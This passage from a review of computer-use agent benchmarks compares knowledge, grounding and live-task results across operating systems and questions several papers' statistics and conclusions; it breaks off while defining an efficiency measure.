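In *AutoGUI-v2*, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were among the best models at identifying what an interface element does, but they located only 3.8% and 6.6% of elements when given their functions. Qwen3-VL-32B, which has had more training on interfaces, located 71.1%. The paper takes these results as evidence that interface training improves a model's ability to locate elements, while the broad knowledge of large commercial models helps them identify functions.

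The locating scores are too low to believe, however. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored 16.8% on ScreenSpot-v2 in the same paper, yet it completed 62.9% of the OSWorld-Verified tasks without being able to run code. An agent that missed five clicks out of six could hardly have done that, so the test probably handled its coordinates wrongly. Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't fit the contrast either, since it did well at both.

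### Do written plans help an agent finish tasks?

Shi and colleagues tried twice to link knowledge to real tasks. First, they added a written plan to each OSWorld instruction and gave both to UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

| Plan added to the instruction | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 24.8% |
| Written by GPT-4o | 27.6% |
| Human steps from OSWorld-Human | 28.2% |
| Written by o3 | 30.8% |

All three kinds of plan helped, and the best added six points, or about 22 tasks. Shi and colleagues conclude that procedure knowledge matters for finishing tasks. The experiment supports that but doesn't show that the agent lacked the knowledge, because written steps would also help an agent that could recognise the right steps but didn't think of them while working.

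o3's plans worked better than the human ones, even though the human ones had passed OSWorld's checker. This is possibly because the human plans are lists of actions, whereas o3's may also explain what a setting is for, as the hint for the comma task did. The difference is only about ten tasks, so it could also be chance. Even with o3's plans, the agent failed more than two thirds of the tasks. Either it could not follow the plans, or the plans were often wrong.

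### Is knowledge necessary for success?

In the second study, Shi and colleagues turned 39 of their questions into tasks. In one question, the model sees a search page with a switch that limits results to Japan and must say whether the limit is on. The matching task is to turn it on, which takes one click. Five models attempted both the questions and the tasks.

No model completed a task after getting the matching question wrong. After a correct answer, they still failed the task at least 80% of the time. Shi and colleagues conclude that knowledge is necessary for success but not sufficient.

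The evidence that knowledge is necessary for completing tasks is much weaker than it appears. Gemini 2.5 Pro and ByteDance's Doubao-V-Pro completed none of the tasks, even when they had answered the questions correctly, so their failures after wrong answers don't show that knowledge is necessary. The conclusion depends on the other three models, which completed few tasks.

The paper gives only percentages, but with 39 items, few counts fit them. GPT-5-Chat completed 5.56% of the tasks whose questions it had answered correctly, which means either one of 18 or two of 36. If it was two of 36, the model answered only three questions wrongly. At the same success rate, it would complete an average of 0.2 of those three tasks, so it is not surprising that it completed none.

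For each model, it is possible to calculate how often chance alone would produce this pattern. Suppose a model answered r of the 39 questions correctly and completed s tasks, and the two had nothing to do with each other. The probability that every success would fall on a correctly answered question is

P = C(r, s) / C(39, s)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

| Model | Success rate after a correct answer | Possible counts (successes / correct answers) | Probability of the pattern by chance |
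|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.0% | From 1/5 to 7/35 | 5% to 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.3% | 1/12, 2/24 or 3/36 | 31% to 78% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 5.6% | 1/18 or 2/36 | 46% to 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | No successes | 100% |
| Doubao-V-Pro | 0% | No successes | 100% |

Chance could therefore explain the result in each row. The three rows with successes are stronger evidence together than separately, but they are not independent tests because the models faced the same tasks. Even a real association could arise because some screens are clearer than others, which would make both the question and the task easier.

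The claim that knowledge is not sufficient is safer, though the study may overstate how far short knowledge falls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed at most three of the 39 tasks, although it does well on OSWorld-Verified, where the tasks are often longer. Shi and colleagues attribute the failures to imprecise clicking. The prompt required absolute pixel coordinates, but some providers shrink screenshots before passing them to the model, so the clicks may have missed because the coordinates were for the smaller image.

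### High knowledge scores and failed web tasks

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that knowledge is not enough. In *Web-CogReasoner*, they tested the same models on questions and on live websites. Their benchmark, Web-CogBench, has 876 items in eight tasks, built largely from 14 websites. It divides knowledge into factual, conceptual and procedural, following a scheme teachers use to plan lessons.

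Web-CogBench excludes other skills less strictly than GUI Knowledge Bench does. A model may have to describe a whole page in its own words, with another model grading the description, or choose the action that closes a pop-up. The live tasks come from WebVoyager, a set of jobs on public websites.

| Model | Web-CogBench | WebVoyager tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Web-CogReasoner | 84.4% | 30.2% |
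| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2% | 54.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.8% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.8% | 2.2% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered most of the questions well but finished almost none of the tasks. Web-CogReasoner, the same model after further training by Guo and colleagues, had the highest knowledge score but finished far fewer tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Web-CogReasoner's training data came from the same collection as the benchmark, so it had been trained on this kind of question.

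An earlier UI-TARS model scored only 46.4% on Web-CogBench. Surprisingly for a model trained to operate interfaces, it closed only 26% of the pop-ups, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B closed 91%. UI-TARS normally works from screenshots and coordinates, but this benchmark also supplies a text description of the page and identifies elements by number. As in GUI Knowledge Bench, an unfamiliar format may account for part of the low score.

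Guo and colleagues also tested whether their model needs to reason in writing to use what it has learned. On four of the WebVoyager sites, it completed an average of 42.9% of tasks with written reasoning. The paper reports an average of 25.4% without it, but the figures for the individual sites average 30.2%, so the benefit is probably nearer 13 points than 18. That is still a large difference, given that the model had the same knowledge training in both cases.

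### What an agent can find out by acting

An agent can sometimes manage without knowing in advance what a control does. *Learn from Move* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) includes a task with ten identical-looking items, each hiding a different message. The first screen gives no clue to which item is the right one, but moving the cursor over an item reveals its message. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 all completed all 150 trials, although they would have had to guess from the first screenshot alone. An agent therefore does not strictly need the knowledge that GUI Knowledge Bench measures, at least where the interface lets it explore safely.

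Other tasks require the agent to learn how an interface responds. In one pair of tasks, it has to drag a shape into a matching outline. In the ordinary version, the shape follows the cursor exactly, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time. In the other, the view moves instead of the cursor, and the shape travels by an unknown multiple of the mouse movement. The multiple changes with each trial, so the agent has to make a small movement, see how far the shape goes and adjust. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 2% of these trials.

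Lu and colleagues then told GPT-6 Astra to explore first and explained that the view would move. On a subset of 50 trials, its successes rose from one to 11. It still failed most trials, even though it now had the general knowledge that a question could have tested. The missing number differed in every trial and could only be found by moving the mouse.

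## Which operating systems and applications do the benchmarks cover?

Tests built on still screenshots often cover four or five operating systems, while most live tests run on only one. The best-known scores on live tests come from OSWorld. Its tasks run on Ubuntu Linux, so the scores are only indirect evidence of how well an agent would do on Windows, a Mac or a phone.

### Coverage at each level

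Several live suites now cover other systems. *AndroidWorld* tests agents in Android apps, and *MobileWorld* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) covers the iPhone. On the desktop, Windows Agent Arena extended OSWorld's approach to Windows, and *macOSWorld* (Yang, Ci and Shou, 2025) extended it to macOS. Two larger macOS suites followed, *MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) and *MacArena*. At the action level, *WinSpot* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests grounding only on Windows.

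In the table, "recorded" covers both single screenshots and recorded sequences.

| Level | Benchmark | Operating systems | Applications | Items | Live or recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | ScreenSpot | iOS, Android, macOS, Windows; also the web | 20+ | 1,272 | Recorded |
| Action | ScreenSpot-Pro | Windows, macOS, Linux | 23 | 1,581 | Recorded |
| Action | WinSpot | Windows | 14 | 5,000+ | Recorded |
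| Plan | VideoGUI | One desktop system | 11 | 178 | Recorded |
| Plan and action | Mind2Web | Web only | 137 websites | 2,350 | Recorded |
| Plan and action | AndroidControl | Android | 833 | 15,283 | Recorded |
| Plan and action | GUI-Odyssey | Android | 201 | 7,735 | Recorded |
| Task | OSWorld | Ubuntu | 9 | 369 | Live |
| Task | OSWorld 2.0 | Linux | 31 websites, plus desktop programs | 108 | Live |
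| Task | Windows Agent Arena | Windows | 12 | 154 | Live |
| Task | macOSWorld | macOS | 30 | 202 | Live |
| Task | MacAgentBench | macOS | 25 | 676 | Live |
| Task | MacArena | macOS | 50 | 421 | Live |
| Task | AndroidWorld | Android | 20 | 116 | Live |
| Task | MobileWorld | Android | 20 | 201 | Live |
| Task | iOSWorld | iOS | 26 | 133 | Live |
| Task | JarvisGUI | Android, Windows, Ubuntu | 31 | 268 | Live |
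| Knowledge | GUI Knowledge Bench | Windows, macOS, Linux, iOS, Android; also the web | 292 | 3,483 | Recorded |
| Knowledge | Web-CogBench | Web only | 14 websites | 876 | Recorded |
| Knowledge, action and task | MMBench-GUI | Windows, macOS, Linux, iOS, Android; also the web | 98 | 8,123 | 7,156 recorded, 967 live |

Most of these figures come from the benchmarks' own papers. The exceptions are the counts for Windows Agent Arena, from Yang and colleagues, and the application counts for ScreenSpot, OSWorld and MMBench-GUI, from the comparison table in GUI Knowledge Bench.

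In the "OS" column of that comparison table, Shi and colleagues count the web as an operating system. The table therefore lists five systems for ScreenSpot instead of four, and six for GUI Knowledge Bench instead of five. It lists one for Web-CogBench, although that benchmark consists only of websites. The table also lists 463 tasks for VideoGUI, compared with 178 in the VideoGUI paper, probably because Shi and colleagues counted subtasks.

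That table lists one operating system for OSWorld. Yang and colleagues list two and add 43 Windows tasks to the usual 369, while Chen and colleagues, who built JarvisGUI, list three. All three counts are defensible because Xie and colleagues designed the OSWorld platform to run Ubuntu, Windows and macOS, but the standard 369 tasks use only Ubuntu.

### Why live suites usually cover one system

Question sets and grounding sets use screenshots, so testers don't need a working copy of the software once the screenshots are taken. Covering another system mostly means collecting and labelling more screenshots. *MPR-GUI* (2025), for example, has matching screenshots from six phone models, in six languages, on both iOS and Android.

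A live task needs a machine that testers can reset, the legal right to run the operating system on it, and a checker that can read the result. All three are awkward on macOS. Yang and colleagues rent Mac minis from Amazon's cloud service to comply with Apple's licence, and according to Fu and colleagues each reset takes 15 minutes. On one machine, the resets alone would take about 50 hours for all 202 tasks. Fu and colleagues instead keep one shared copy of macOS and store only the changes that each run makes. Their machines start in 30 seconds, so the resets for 676 tasks take less than six hours.

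Checkers also stop working when the operating system changes. Fu and colleagues took 63 tasks from an earlier suite, macOSArena, but had to verify every task and rewrite the checkers because a newer version of macOS had changed the scripting commands and application layouts they relied on.

Linux avoids many of these problems. OSWorld's desktop programs are LibreOffice, GIMP, VLC, Thunderbird, Visual Studio Code and Chrome, which are free and mostly open-source, so other teams can copy the whole machine. But the range of software is narrow. *MMSkills* (2026) uses 360 of the tasks, of which 47 are in LibreOffice's spreadsheet program and 47 are in its presentation program, or 26% combined.

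Most of OSWorld's applications also run on Windows and macOS. Yang and colleagues count only one of the nine as exclusive to one operating system, compared with seven of 12 in Windows Agent Arena and 28 of 30 in macOSWorld. Skill in GIMP on Ubuntu should be useful in GIMP on a Mac, even if the agent has trouble with the Mac's own settings.

### Android phones and iPhones

AndroidWorld has 116 task templates, which it fills in with different values so that an agent can't memorise the answers. Each template comes with code that prepares the phone, checks its state afterwards and undoes the changes. At launch, the best agent completed 30.6% of the tasks. By December 2025 several agents had passed 90%, and Kong and colleagues judged the benchmark saturated.

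According to the *MobileWorld* project page, the benchmark's tasks take 27.8 steps on average, compared with 14.3 in its predecessor, AndroidWorld, and 62.2% of them involve more than one app, compared with 9.5%. In the conference version, *MobileWorld* (2026), the best agent with separate planning and acting components completed 51.7% of the tasks, and the best single model completed 20.9%. Some tasks also require the agent to ask the user questions or call external software tools, so harder on-screen work isn't the only reason scores are lower than on AndroidWorld.

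iPhone apps are harder to test. Apple's system is closed, and outside testers can read the structure of an app's screen only through Apple's own testing tools, which need a Mac. Jang and colleagues therefore wrote 26 apps of their own, including a bank, a messaging service and a food delivery app, and ran them in Apple's iPhone simulator. All the apps hold data about one invented person, Jordan Avery. A food order in one app appears as a charge in the bank app and a receipt in the mail app, and one task is to find all three and note any difference in price.

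A language model, GPT-5.4 Mini, judges each trajectory. Its verdicts matched human verdicts in 89% of 128 runs, all by Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows pass rates for three of the six agents.

| Model | Screenshots alone | With accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.3% | 51.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.6% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 26.3% | 15.8% |

Jang and colleagues attribute the stronger models' gain to privileged access to the interface. That access included the tree, but it also let most agents open an app directly and tap a control by its identifier, which saves steps. On tasks that require the agent to infer Jordan's habits, Claude Opus 4.6 used an average of 49.4 of its 50 permitted steps when it had only screenshots. Most of those runs must have ended at or near the limit, so a higher limit might narrow the gap.

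### Windows and macOS

Windows is widespread in offices, but recent live results for it are scarce. Windows Agent Arena checks results with programs, as OSWorld does, but it has no tasks that span several applications, according to Fu and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks. *WindowsWorld* (2026) contains professional tasks, 78% of which involve more than one application, and also checks intermediate results. The best agents completed about 20% of its tasks, a far lower share than agents of the same period completed on OSWorld, though longer tasks could explain much of the difference.

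An agent on Windows often has to rely on the screenshot. Hui and colleagues point out that developers build Windows programs with several frameworks, and that many of these programs lack a usable accessibility tree.

The published scores on macOSWorld, a benchmark for macOS, date from mid-2025. Excluding tasks in iMovie and Xcode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 44.4% of the tasks in English and OpenAI's computer-use agent completed 33.3%. No agent exceeded 19.4% on the iMovie and Xcode tasks.

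Scores from 2026 come mainly from MacAgentBench. In Fu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 completed 58.4% of the benchmark's tasks using only screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Alibaba's Qwen Team and XLANG Lab report 69.2% for their own model in *Qwen-CUA* (2026). In *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026), GPT-5.4 completed 25 of 28 selected tasks that require the graphical interface, but it could also run commands and read the accessibility data.

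### One suite in five languages

macOSWorld offers 171 of its tasks in English, Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Russian, and changes the language of the whole system as well as the instruction. The average success rate of six agents fell from 19.3% in English to 13.7% in Arabic. The paper describes this as a 28.8% drop, which is relative to the English score; the absolute drop is 5.6 percentage points.

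There are also large differences between agents that the average doesn't show. Claude's score fell from 44.4% to 31.6% in Arabic, but it did equally badly in Chinese. OpenAI's agent fell to 28.1% in Arabic but scored 39.2% in Russian, higher than in English. Three of the six agents completed fewer than 10% of the tasks in every language, so they add little to the comparison.

One likely cause of the trouble with Arabic is the mirrored interface, since Claude sometimes clicked where a control would have been in a left-to-right layout. GPT-4o translated the instructions, and Yang and colleagues checked them by translating them back into English, but some awkward wording may have remained and lowered the scores.

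### Tasks that cross devices

People often start a job on one device and finish it on another. Chen and colleagues test this in JarvisGUI with Android, Windows and Ubuntu machines that share a network drive. They wrote 118 short tasks for single devices and used a program to combine them into 150 longer ones. Each short task has defined inputs and outputs, so a spreadsheet produced in one task can be the input to any task that accepts a file.

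In one of the longer tasks, the agent has to compare two text files on the computer, send the differences to the phone, add a line there, send the file back and count its lines. The agent compared the files correctly and opened the browser to upload the result, but then switched to the phone without sending the file and looked for it there.

At each step, a planning model sees all three screens and chooses a device and an action, and a second model finds the point to click. The best pair of models in the main test completed 42.4% of the short tasks and 8.0% of the long ones. Using Kimi K2.6 as the planner instead raised these figures to 48.3% and 11.3%. When work on one device depended on work on another, each pair completed one task in 50.

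Much of the overall fall could come from length alone. The long tasks have about three parts each, and an agent with an independent 42.4% chance of completing each part would complete all three 7.6% of the time. Length doesn't explain the whole fall, though, because the best agent finished only 26% of the parts when they were on different devices and did not depend on each other. Chen and colleagues think that handling three screens at once confuses the models. The limit of 50 steps for the whole task may also have left too few steps for the later parts.

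### Does skill carry over between systems?

*Qwen-CUA* tests the same four models on Ubuntu and macOS, using only screenshots, mouse and keyboard on both systems.

| Model | OSWorld-Verified (Ubuntu) | MacAgentBench (macOS) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-CUA | 86.2% | 69.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.7 | 73.3% | 57.1% |

Qwen-CUA beats Qwen3.7, the team's earlier model, by 13 points on Ubuntu and 12 on macOS. It also does much better on scientific software and on a suite of more than 200 applications. These broad gains suggest that the model learned more than OSWorld's programs, but they don't prove that skill learned on one system transfers to another, because the training covered a wide range of desktop software and may have included macOS.

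In the same table, Claude Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by about five points on Ubuntu but trails it by eight on macOS, so a ranking from one operating system may not hold on another. MacAgentBench has four variants of each of 169 basic tasks, so the eight-point difference corresponds to only about 14 basic tasks and could partly be chance.

*MacArena* found a similar reversal on macOS. It combines tasks adapted from OSWorld and macOSWorld with 49 new ones written for the Mac. The models ranked differently on the adapted and new tasks, and one leading model fell more than 26% behind. The paper concludes that high scores on existing benchmarks can reflect familiarity with their tasks instead of general skill. That is plausible, but new tasks can also be harder for reasons unrelated to the operating system. Running each adapted task on both Ubuntu and macOS would separate the two explanations, since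 only the operating system would change.

Older agents had trouble on unfamiliar systems. *AndroidWorld* reports that an agent designed for desktop websites did less well after being adapted to Android. On macOS, the small UI-TARS model looked for the Apple menu at the bottom left of the screen, where many versions of Windows have the Start button. ShowUI, another small model, could locate controls reasonably well but tried to open Settings by scrolling on the desktop. The ability to locate controls seems to carry over to a new system more easily than knowledge of where the system keeps things.

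In JarvisGUI, all six clicking models did worst on Windows. The best model overall completed 60.7% of the short Ubuntu tasks and 15.8% of the Windows ones. Chen and colleagues suspect the models had seen too little Windows software in training. But the tasks differ between systems, and all six models worked with the same planner, which would have lowered all their Windows scores if it was weak on Windows. Kimi K2.6 narrowed the gap only slightly.

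The operating system may matter less than how familiar the interface looks. In WinSpot, where every screenshot comes from Windows, SeeClick found 70.6% of the targets in the Microsoft Store and web applications but 16.6% in system tools. GPT-4V found 58.1% and 6.3%. Both models are old, but these gaps within Windows are as wide as many gaps between operating systems.

The ranking of agents also changed with the type of task in *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which let real users set their own tasks on Windows or Ubuntu and compare two anonymous agents. In a sample of 1,000 tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first both on those that resembled OSWorld's and on those that did not, but UI-TARS-1.5 ranked higher on the OSWorld-like tasks than on the others.

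### Software, languages and settings with little coverage

Expensive professional programs appear mostly in recorded tests. ScreenSpot-Pro has screenshots of AutoCAD and Photoshop, and VideoGUI has recordings of Premiere Pro, but a high score on either doesn't show that an agent can finish a drawing or edit a film. Live suites tend to use free alternatives, probably because of the cost and licensing involved in putting a paid program on hundreds of virtual machines. *OSWORLD 2.0* adds the video editor Shotcut, the audio editor REAPER and the data-analysis program LabPlot. People use these programs for real work, but an agent that works well in Shotcut may still fail in Premiere Pro.

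Benchmark builders make replicas of services that are impractical to test agents on. The websites in OSWorld 2.0 and the apps in iOSWorld imitate familiar products but lack their clutter and frequent redesigns.

Few benchmarks change the language of the interface. macOSWorld tests agents on a live interface in five languages, and *MPR-GUI* uses screenshots in English, Chinese, French, Russian, Japanese and Thai. Neither includes Spanish or Hindi. *WindowsWorld* gives some instructions in other languages, but its interface is essentially in one language, so an agent given a request in Chinese never has to find the matching command in a Chinese menu.

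Accessibility settings have even less coverage. Large text can push a button off the screen, and a high-contrast theme can change the colours a model uses to recognise an icon. People who rely on such settings might benefit especially from computer-use agents. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that JarvisGUI has no tasks designed for disabled or elderly users and propose adding some, such as adjusting the accessibility settings on several devices.

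## Does a high score at one level predict success at another?

An agent that gets 90% of its clicks right can still fail most long tasks, because a task can take dozens of clicks. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent and it can't repair mistakes, it finishes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ, as with whole-sequence match on recorded tasks. With p = 0.9, it finishes 53% of six-step tasks and 4% of 30-step tasks. With p = 0.99, it finishes only 5% of 300-step tasks.

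Most mistakes in software can be repaired, however. Suppose that after a failed step the agent notices the problem and tries again with probability r, and that the failed attempt did no harm. The step may succeed at the first attempt, the second or a later one, so its overall chance of success is

p + p(1 − p)r + p[(1 − p)r]² + … = p / (1 − (1 − p)r)

With p and r both at 0.9, this comes to 98.9% per step, and the agent finishes about 72% of 30-step tasks. Retrying adds only about three attempts per task. The table gives the chance of finishing a 30-step task for other values.

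| Steps right at the first attempt | No recovery (r = 0) | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 20% | 72% |
| 95% | 21% | 46% | 85% |
| 99% | 74% | 86% | 97% |

On long tasks, an agent with 90% click accuracy and good recovery does about as well as one with 99% accuracy and no recovery, yet the second agent would score nine points higher on a single-click test. Two agents with 90% accuracy would get the same score on that test, even if one finished 4% of long tasks and the other 72%.

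### Sequences that end at the first wrong click

*MedSPOT* (Shakeel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) is a test in which r is zero. Its 216 tasks, set in ten medical imaging programs, average 2.8 steps. At every step the model gets a recorded screen and a written instruction for the next click, so it has nothing to plan. The first wrong click ends the task.

The last column of the table shows what pⁿ would predict if every step were as hard as the first.

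| Model | First click right | Whole sequence right | Predicted by pⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Actor-7B | 65.0% | 43.5% | 30% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.0% | 35.0% | 28% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 57.5% | 30.8% | 22% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 45.0% | 26.6% | 11% |
| CogAgent-9B | 27.1% | 15.4% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 16.5% | 2.8% | 1% |

First-click accuracy ranks these six models in the same order as completed sequences do, but it greatly overstates how often they finish. The formula pⁿ understates it. When GUI-Actor got the first click right, it completed 67% of the sequences, which works out at about 80% per remaining step. Its errors must therefore be concentrated in certain tasks, perhaps in programs whose icons it doesn't recognise, and this clustering makes pⁿ too low.

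Some of the figures should be read with caution. GUI-Actor chooses a patch of the image instead of an exact point, and models that do this get a margin of tolerance around their answer, so its lead may come partly from a looser rule. The paper also counts 127 failures for UI-TARS. Since each unfinished task should have exactly one failure, that would mean UI-TARS completed 41% of the tasks, not 31%. A third measure, the step hit rate, is hard to use because the paper defines it as progress before the first failure but later treats it as the accuracy of steps scored separately.

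MedSPOT ends a task at the first mistake. This makes sense for some of its tasks, such as deleting a patient's study, where a wrong click could remove the wrong record. But opening the wrong menu in an image viewer also ends the task, and in the real program a person would just close the menu.

### From nine clicks in ten to a quarter of tasks

PrecogUI, the phone agent that runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored much higher at finding click targets than at completing tasks. On ScreenSpot, the set of single-click items on everyday screens, it found 97.5% of text targets and 82.2% of icons in the desktop part, and 94.6% of text targets and 91.7% of icons in the web part. On OSWorld, Kang and colleagues report that it completed 20.7% of tasks with a 15-step limit and 27.5% with a 50-step limit.

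Compounding errors could produce a gap this large on their own. The four ScreenSpot figures average 91.5%, and an agent with that accuracy and no recovery would finish 27.5% of tasks that take 14 or 15 steps. But PrecogUI can recover from mistakes, and many OSWorld tasks need fewer actions than that. On OSWorld, PrecogUI must also choose the steps itself, whereas each ScreenSpot instruction describes what to look for. It's impossible to tell from two scores how much each of these factors contributed, and Kang and colleagues caution that the ScreenSpot results don't establish that the agent can complete desktop or web tasks.

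Comparing more models helps a little. The table combines grounding scores from *GUI-Actor* (2025), which introduced the model of that name, with OSWorld scores from Kang and colleagues for a 15-step limit. PrecogUI's grounding score also comes from Kang and colleagues.

| Model | ScreenSpot | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld, 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.3% | 0.8% | 5.0% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 82.5% | 18.9% | 14.6% |
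| Aguvis-72B | 89.2% | Not given | 17.0% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 89.5% | 35.7% | 18.7% |
| UI-TARS-72B | 88.4% | 38.1% | 22.7% |
| PrecogUI | 91.2% | Not given | 20.7% |

ScreenSpot separates GPT-4o from the other models but does little to predict how the four models that score above 88% rank on OSWorld. Of those four, UI-TARS-72B has the lowest ScreenSpot score and the highest OSWorld score. The four models with ScreenSpot-Pro scores rank in the same order on OSWorld, which would happen by chance one time in 24. A harder grounding test may predict OSWorld scores better simply because good models still differ on it. Larger models may also be better at both clicking and planning, in which case better clicking need not be the cause of their higher OSWorld scores.

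Kang and colleagues' table lists UI-TARS-7B at 82.3% on ScreenSpot, nine points below PrecogUI. But the score in every category is identical to the one *GUI-Actor* lists for the smaller UI-TARS-2B, so PrecogUI's real lead is probably smaller, at about two points, which is similar to its lead on OSWorld.

*GUI-Actor* offers a closer comparison, between its own 7-billion-parameter model and a version of Aguvis trained on the same data. GUI-Actor led by three points on ScreenSpot (88.3% to 85.1%) and by 25 on ScreenSpot-Pro (40.7% to 15.6%). On 49 live Windows tasks, GUI-Actor, with GPT-4o as its planner, completed six (12.2%) and Aguvis completed two (4.0%). Two equally good agents would produce a split at least this favourable to GUI-Actor about 13% of the time.

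### Evidence on recovery

Kang and colleagues also tested how agents cope with disturbances such as pop-ups, blank screens and sudden changes of layout. Their benchmark, InterfereBench, has 1,160 tasks in 34 apps, with each task based on a recording of 14 to 37 steps. They replay each task without disturbances and then with them.

With an instruction for every step, PrecogUI scored 79.2% on the undisturbed version of InterfereBench and UI-TARS-1.5 scored 74.5%. With disturbances, PrecogUI fell to 68.4% and UI-TARS-1.5 to 45.0%. The gap grew from about 5 points to about 23, and a test without disturbances would have shown only the smaller gap. The size of the larger gap is less certain because the same team built PrecogUI and InterfereBench, and trained part of PrecogUI on InterfereBench data.

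PrecogUI began a recovery in 18.6% of its InterfereBench runs, and 71.2% of those runs got back on course. If an agent recovers from 70% of its mistakes (r = 0.7) and gets each step right 90% of the time (p = 0.9), it would finish 37% of 30-step tasks. The true r is probably lower, since the 71.2% leaves out mistakes the agent never noticed. Some recoveries also restored a saved state of the emulator, which a person using a real phone can't do.

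Disturbances also did more harm later in a task. One disturbance in the first five steps lowered UI-TARS's success rate by 3.0 points, but one after step 20 lowered it by 16.4. If p and r stayed constant throughout a task, a disturbance would reduce the success rate by the same proportion whenever it came. Agents may get worse at recovering as the record of earlier steps grows, or recovery may be harder in the late stages of long tasks. Either way, a recovery rate measured in short tasks could be too high for long ones.

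### Replacing the grounding model

MMBench-GUI allows a more direct test, because Wang and colleagues could change one part of an agent and keep the tasks the same. The first two of its four levels are multiple-choice questions and grounding items, largely on the same screenshots. The other two are live tasks, 719 in one application and 248 that involve several. Most of the live tasks come from OSWorld, AndroidWorld, WebArena and Windows Agent Arena, and the team wrote 70 new ones for macOS. The table gives scores from mid-2025, with a limit of 50 steps. The first column averages scores on the easy, medium and hard questions.

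| Agent | Understanding | Grounding | One application | Several applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 2.9% | 9.4% | 3.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.7% | 4.7% | 8.0% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 66.3% | 41.8% | 13.7% | 2.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Not tested | 64.3% | 23.0% | 6.0% |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 39.2% | 74.3% | 25.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4o, with UGround locating controls | Same as GPT-4o | 65.7% | 25.1% | 4.3% |
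| GPT-4o, with UI-TARS-1.5-7B locating controls | Same as GPT-4o | 64.3% | 26.6% | 8.8% |

In the last two rows, GPT-4o decides what to do and describes the control, and a specialised model finds it on the screen. Adding UI-TARS-1.5-7B multiplied GPT-4o's success rate in single applications by 2.8. This is good evidence that poor grounding had been holding GPT-4o back. (The paper's text says the rate rose from 6.13% to 17.50% with UGround, but those are efficiency scores. The success rates in its tables are 9.35% and 25.07%.)

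Wang and colleagues conclude that grounding is the main bottleneck, because a stronger planner multiplied success by only 1.15. That figure appears to compare UI-TARS-1.5-7B working alone (23.0%) with the same model locating controls for GPT-4o (26.6%). The grounding change was much larger. It cut the share of controls missed from 97% to 36%, while the planner change replaced a planner that already worked. If the original agent had clicked accurately but planned very badly, a better planner would probably have raised success more than better grounding.

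The average also obscures large differences between platforms. With GPT-4o as the planner, success rose by 10 points on Windows, 11 on Android and 12 on the web, but fell by 7 on Linux and 3 on macOS. Linux accounts for more than a third of the single-application tasks, so its result lowers the average. Changing the planner made a substantial difference on every platform except perhaps macOS, where 3 points is one task.

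Among the five agents in the table that use a single model, grounding and single-application success correlate at 0.97, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. But two of the five could hardly click at all, and two others are versions of UI-TARS. The relationship is much weaker among agents that can all click reasonably well. Wang and colleagues later published grounding scores for newer models, and *Mobile-Agent-v3.5* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists results on OSWorld-Verified.

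| Agent | MMBench-GUI grounding | OSWorld-Verified |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 64.3% | 27.4% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 71.3% | 34.8% |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 74.3% | 27.1% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 78.1% | 28.2% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 79.3% | 34.9% |

Here the correlation is only 0.33. OpenCUA-32B's grounding score may be too low, because on Android the model did far worse when controls were described by appearance than when they were described by function, which is usually harder. Excluding that model raises the correlation to 0.57 but leaves only four agents.

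Grounding doesn't predict success well across platforms either. UI-TARS-72B-DPO located 78% of the controls on websites and 60% of those on Linux, yet it completed 10% of the single-application web tasks and 31% of the Linux ones. The tasks come from different benchmarks, so the web tasks may be harder.

### Scores for understanding, efficiency and longer tasks

The understanding scores in MMBench-GUI don't match task success. UI-TARS-72B-DPO came third of the four models tested on the questions but first on the tasks. However, problems with the questions may explain the mismatch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first version of every question and its answer, and OpenAI models then corrected them, but Claude scored only 38%. Wang and colleagues mention trouble extracting answers from some models' output, which could explain the low score. When reviewers checked a sample of 900 questions, they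 discarded 9.45% as ambiguous.

A correct answer to a question with m options earns only (m − 1)/m of a point, so a perfect score would be 75% with four options and 83% with six. The top model, InternVL3-72B, scored 76% to 79%, which may have been close to the maximum.

The benchmark also measures how quickly agents work, which matters because retries use up steps. Its efficiency–quality area (EQA) treats the tasks as one long run with a total budget of N × t_max steps, where N is the number of tasks and t_max the limit for each. If R(u) is the share of all tasks completed by the time the agent has used a fraction u of the budget, then

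EQA = ∫₀¹ R(u) du

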